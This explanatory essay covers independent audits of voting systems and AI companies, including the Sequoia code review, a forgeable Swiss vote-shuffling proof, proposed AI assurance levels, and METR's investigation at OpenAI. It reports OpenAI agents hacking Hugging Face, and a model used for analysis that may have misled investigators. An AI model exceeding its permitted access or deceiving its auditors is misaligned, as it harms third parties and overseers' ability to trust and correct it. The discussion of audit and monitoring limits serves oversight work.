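Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors must say what access they had, because otherwise readers can't interpret the result. For example, "an independent auditor found no violations" could describe an auditor who spent an afternoon reading the supplier's report or one who spent six months examining the code.

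### California's voting machines

In 2007, California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned a review of voting systems already certified for use in the state. According to the California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review*, computer scientists from the University of California led separate teams for source code, documents and accessibility, and "red teams" that tried to break into the machines. Blaze's *California voting systems code review now released* puts the number of researchers at 42. They examined systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia.

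A voting system's governance properties include counting only votes recorded by an authorised machine and refusing results that somebody has altered on the way to the election office. *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007) found that Sequoia's system did not reliably refuse altered results. A poll worker with physical access to a cartridge of results could change the recorded votes before the count, and sometimes add invented results for other precincts. Almost all the cryptographic keys were written permanently into the system and were apparently identical in every machine the company shipped. Anyone who got hold of a similar machine in another state could therefore extract the keys that protected elections in every California county using the system.

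A test that cast a hundred votes and checked the totals would reveal neither fault, because both concern how the system handles improper inputs. The shared keys are also easier to find in the code than from outside. However, code alone doesn't show that an attack works on a real machine, so the red teams' results matter too. Bishop (2007) reports in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that the teams showed the security of all three systems could be compromised.

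Blaze and colleagues had just over six weeks to review more than 800,000 lines of code in the Sequoia voting system. At their estimate of 100 lines an hour, reading it all once would have taken 8,000 hours. They therefore concentrated on the parts most important to security and made no claim that the rest of the code was sound. They warned that such a review is particularly unlikely to find a deliberately hidden back door. They also didn't check that the source code matched the program in the voting machines, and they lacked the tools to build the whole system themselves. The review didn't cover how counties configured and used the machines.

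The suppliers based their defence on that last point. IT World Canada quoted a Sequoia spokeswoman as saying that the tests "did not employ the processes and procedures" of an actual election. In its formal reply, Sequoia Voting Systems (2007) argued that equipment is only one part of an election, alongside people and processes. Hart InterCivic (2007) made a similar argument and told the state that its system was "safe, secure and accurate".

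The suppliers were right that the red teams had left out such safeguards. Bishop says that the teams made no assumptions about procedures that might compensate for weaknesses in the machines. Blaze and colleagues agreed that the practical danger depended heavily on each county's locks, seals and staff, but added that many of these safeguards seemed to depend on much more secure software than the counties had. Blaze responded to the charge that the red teams were unrealistic by saying that they succeeded because the built-in security "simply [doesn't] work properly" (quoted in Schneier, *More on the California Voting Machine Review*). Rubin, a security researcher, points out in *Debunking the "laboratory" defense* (2007) that the suppliers stood to lose business if the state withdrew its approval.

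That gives the suppliers a motive but doesn't answer their argument. A better answer is that anyone who relies on procedures to make up for faulty software needs evidence that the procedures work. A county could test whether its staff would notice a broken seal, just as the gateway's owners could test whether a manager notices a planted defect. The reviewers did not have that evidence, and the parts of the suppliers' replies quoted here don't provide any.

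Bowen accepted part of each side's case. ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security* reports that she withdrew certification from all three systems and then restored it with additional security conditions.

The case of a fourth supplier, Election Systems & Software (ES&S), shows how much an auditor benefits from a client with authority. electionline Weekly (2007) reports that the state gave suppliers 30 days from 26 March to hand over their materials. ES&S supplied its code on 26 June, a few days after Bowen began seeking it from the escrow company that held a copy. That was too late for the university teams to review it, so Bowen hired a contractor instead, according to the California Secretary of State. The state withdrew approval of the ES&S system in August and restored it, with conditions, the following January.

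### Switzerland's proof of a correct count

In early 2019, Swiss Post published the source code of an internet voting system developed by the Spanish company Scytl. The system had a built-in proof meant to let outsiders verify the count without trusting the computers that produced it.

Several servers in turn shuffle and re-encrypt the votes so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. A dishonest server could replace votes during this step, so each server has to publish a mathematical proof that the same votes came out as went in, and a separate program checks the proof. In March 2019, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague reported that a server could forge this proof.

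The fault was in the commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A server commits to a number early in the proof and opens the envelope later, and it must not be able to change the number in between. In simplified form, the server commits to m by choosing a random number r and publishing

C = g<sup>m</sup> · h<sup>r</sup>

where g and h are public. This works only if nobody knows the number a for which h = g<sup>a</sup>. Suppose the server does know it, and a is 2. If the server commits to m = 10 with r = 5, the exponent of g is 10 + 2 × 5 = 20. It can later open the same envelope as m = 4 with r = 8, because 4 + 2 × 8 is also 20. The real numbers are enormous, but the trick is the same.

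The published code let a server generate these public values without proving that it didn't know the relationship between them. A server that did know it could alter votes and still produce a proof that the checking program accepted, so the oracle, in the terms used here, was wrong. Black-box tests would be unlikely to reveal this, because an honest server's proofs are valid and the checker also accepts forged ones. The researchers needed to see how the code generated the values.

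Swiss Post confirmed the error and asked Scytl to correct it. Swiss Post also said that an attacker would need control of its secure computers and help from insiders with specialist knowledge, and that this version of the system had not been used in a real vote. The first part of the reply resembles the American suppliers' defence, but it is weaker here because the proof was supposed to protect voters even if somebody controlled those computers. Later that month, the same researchers reported a further flaw, which also affected the version that some cantons were using, and Swiss Post withdrew the system from the May vote. The Federal Chancellery, which oversees electronic voting, announced a review of how it certifies and authorises such systems.

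### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much an audit of a leading AI company can establish. The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
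|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of black-box use, with the option to switch filters off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to internals; samples of logs; interviews | Negligence; a favourable selection of test results | Faults in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
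| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks of hardware; unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated |

The difference between the lower two levels matters for the fifth premise. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them about its systems. They might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new cyberattacks. At AAL-2, auditors verify that the models they examine are the ones the company is running, and they repeat a sample of the company's own tests. After checking, they might report that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular product.

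Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 with some investment. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

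The scale should make vague claims harder to sustain, since a company that announces an AAL-1 audit is acknowledging that the auditors couldn't have detected deliberate concealment. It is still a proposal, and several of its 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical obstacles but also stand to benefit from more auditing.

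### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records for six days at its premises. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in unusual detail what they could and couldn't see.

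| They had | They did not have |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | Direct access to the data on OpenAI's infrastructure |
| About 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents used | Any way to query the main model involved |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Permission to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs |

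OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the period formally began on 26 June, but that almost all the data came from 7 July or later.

Because OpenAI selected the records, the investigators had to consider what might be missing. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators said this was too limited, and OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for any agent that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, looked for each one's author among the transcripts, and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant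 messages. The gateway's auditor could do the same by picking payments from the bank's statement and looking for each one in the gate's log. The method checks one set of records against another, but OpenAI supplied both sets here and also attested that the transcripts were unredacted.

METR's policy is not to accept payment for such assessments, and OpenAI did not pay for this one. OpenAI did provide free use of its models to analyse the records. Wijk and colleagues value that use at about $400,000, which alone falls within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of a whole AAL-1 audit.

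OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators negotiated wording to mark these removals, and stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked removal concerns how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone.

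Commenters on the LessWrong forum disagreed about whether to call *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* independent. One argued that OpenAI had editorial control and could refuse access next time if it disliked the result. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when the data proved inadequate, and a third thought the report was much better than OpenAI's account alone.

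The terms limit what the investigators can conclude. They can support claims about what the agents did in the records they examined, and say where OpenAI withheld something. They can't say whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern or whether OpenAI's repairs will work, because those questions were out of scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for more access, so that outside experts can run the models involved and analyse their training data.

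### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, researchers who worked on safety and making its models follow human intentions. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

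The researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job, and believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

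OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that its own investigation confirmed this. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. OpenAI denies abandoning its commitment to outside evaluators. When the three published a letter urging it to keep working with outside researchers, it said it agreed with their recommendations.

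The quoted statements don't identify the information involved, so outsiders can't tell from them which account is right. The dispute matters for auditing either way, because an auditor who relies on interviews needs staff to answer freely, and the researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to. A company also has a legitimate interest in controlling what information leaves it. Written rules on what staff may tell the auditor, agreed before an audit begins, would protect both interests. Brundage and colleagues recommend such agreements, together with protected channels for whistleblowers.

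### Pledges and powers

OpenAI admitted METR voluntarily. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ. A pledge like this can widen access quickly, but the company can also narrow or withdraw it.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission more leverage. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose AI model or appoint independent experts to do so, and may request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a company that refuses. The law therefore allows both black-box and white-box audits, but experts who get the source code may not have time to read it, as the Sequoia reviewers found.

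Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, a rule borrowed from financial auditing. Without such a rule, a company that expects a bad result does better by keeping the auditor out. California did something similar when it withdrew approval from ES&S.

### Secrecy and security

Companies object that auditors may leak trade secrets or have them stolen. The theft of a powerful AI model may also harm the public. While lobbying on the EU's law in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated, and the Swiss case is a counterexample for software in general.

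Auditors can often examine secrets without taking them away. The Sequoia reviewers worked in a locked room with an alarm, a safe and no internet connection. They kept the code in the safe when nobody was there, let nobody else in, including cleaners, and destroyed all proprietary material at the end. They published their findings but put details such as file names and line numbers in a confidential annex.

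For AI models, Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors can run white-box tests while the model stays on the developer's servers. Auditors could also develop tests on a mock model for the developer to run on the real one. Such interfaces need careful design, because some combinations of internal values would let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried evaluations in secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems not in production.

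Two incidents at METR in 2026 show that the risk is real. METR (2026) reports that one researcher ran an application with a fault that silently switched off its login check, so for several days it let in strangers it should have refused. An attacker stole a key to publicly available AI models and used about $600,000 worth of computing over three weeks. In May, METR accidentally exposed a database that was supposed to contain no sensitive material but included some results from non-public models. An outside researcher found and reported the fault.

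METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. In the first, its internal barriers helped, because the researcher had no access to confidential models or data. In the second, METR was partly lucky, since attackers had probed the same database without finding the fault. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public applications from its internal systems. These incidents are a good argument for requiring auditors to meet security standards, and for letting them work on the audited company's premises when the material is especially sensitive. They are a weaker argument against access, since a company's own employees can leak secrets too. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be the greater risk, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

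### Auditors paid by the audited

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason not to upset it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, draw income from several clients and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. At assurance level AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor.

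California's review met that condition, because the state commissioned the university and the suppliers did not choose the reviewers. METR declined payment from OpenAI but still needed OpenAI's permission, data and computing, and will need them again for any future investigation. Refusing a fee therefore removes one source of pressure on an auditor but leaves it dependent on the supplier for access. The gateway's supplier could reduce that dependence by guaranteeing the auditor access for several years and agreeing not to withdraw it over a bad report.

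Independence also doesn't make an auditor competent or an audit complete. Four firms reviewed parts of Balancer's code, but their reviews didn't prevent the attack.

### Too few auditors

There may not be enough qualified people to do all this work. California's 42 researchers had only a few weeks to examine three systems, and Schneier quotes Bishop as calling time "the major problem with this study". METR and Redwood sent three people to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

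The three investigators could not have read all the material themselves, so they used AI agents to search and summarise it. They relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol for this analysis, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors and often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Automation can help a small team cover more material, but somebody then has to check the model's judgments. Using a model from another company would at least reduce the risk that it shares the faults of the system under audit.

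Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation, audit teams that combine several organisations' expertise, and a body that audits the auditors. Their levels also allow some rationing, since a company whose failures would do little harm may need only the cheapest audit. But they acknowledge that rapid growth could lower standards and turn audits into box-ticking.

### When the system changes

An audit describes the system at one point in time. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model, the software around it or the way people use it. Conventional software has the same problem, as Balancer found with the pools its developers added after an audit.

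Repeating the whole audit after every change would be too expensive. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of each check to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors might review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, and examine a new model when the company trains or releases it. Automatic monitoring would cover settings and behaviour, which can change at any time. Auditors would list the conditions under which each finding remains valid, and the finding would lapse when any of them no longer held.

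For the gateway, the audit report could specify the program's hash, the daily limit of 50,000 euros and the list of jobs allowed to send payments. If a programmer altered the edit function a week later, the hash would change and the finding about old approvals would lapse until somebody retested it. Readers would learn of this only if someone kept comparing the live system with the report. The auditor would therefore need continuing access, which costs more and gives the auditor more secrets to protect.
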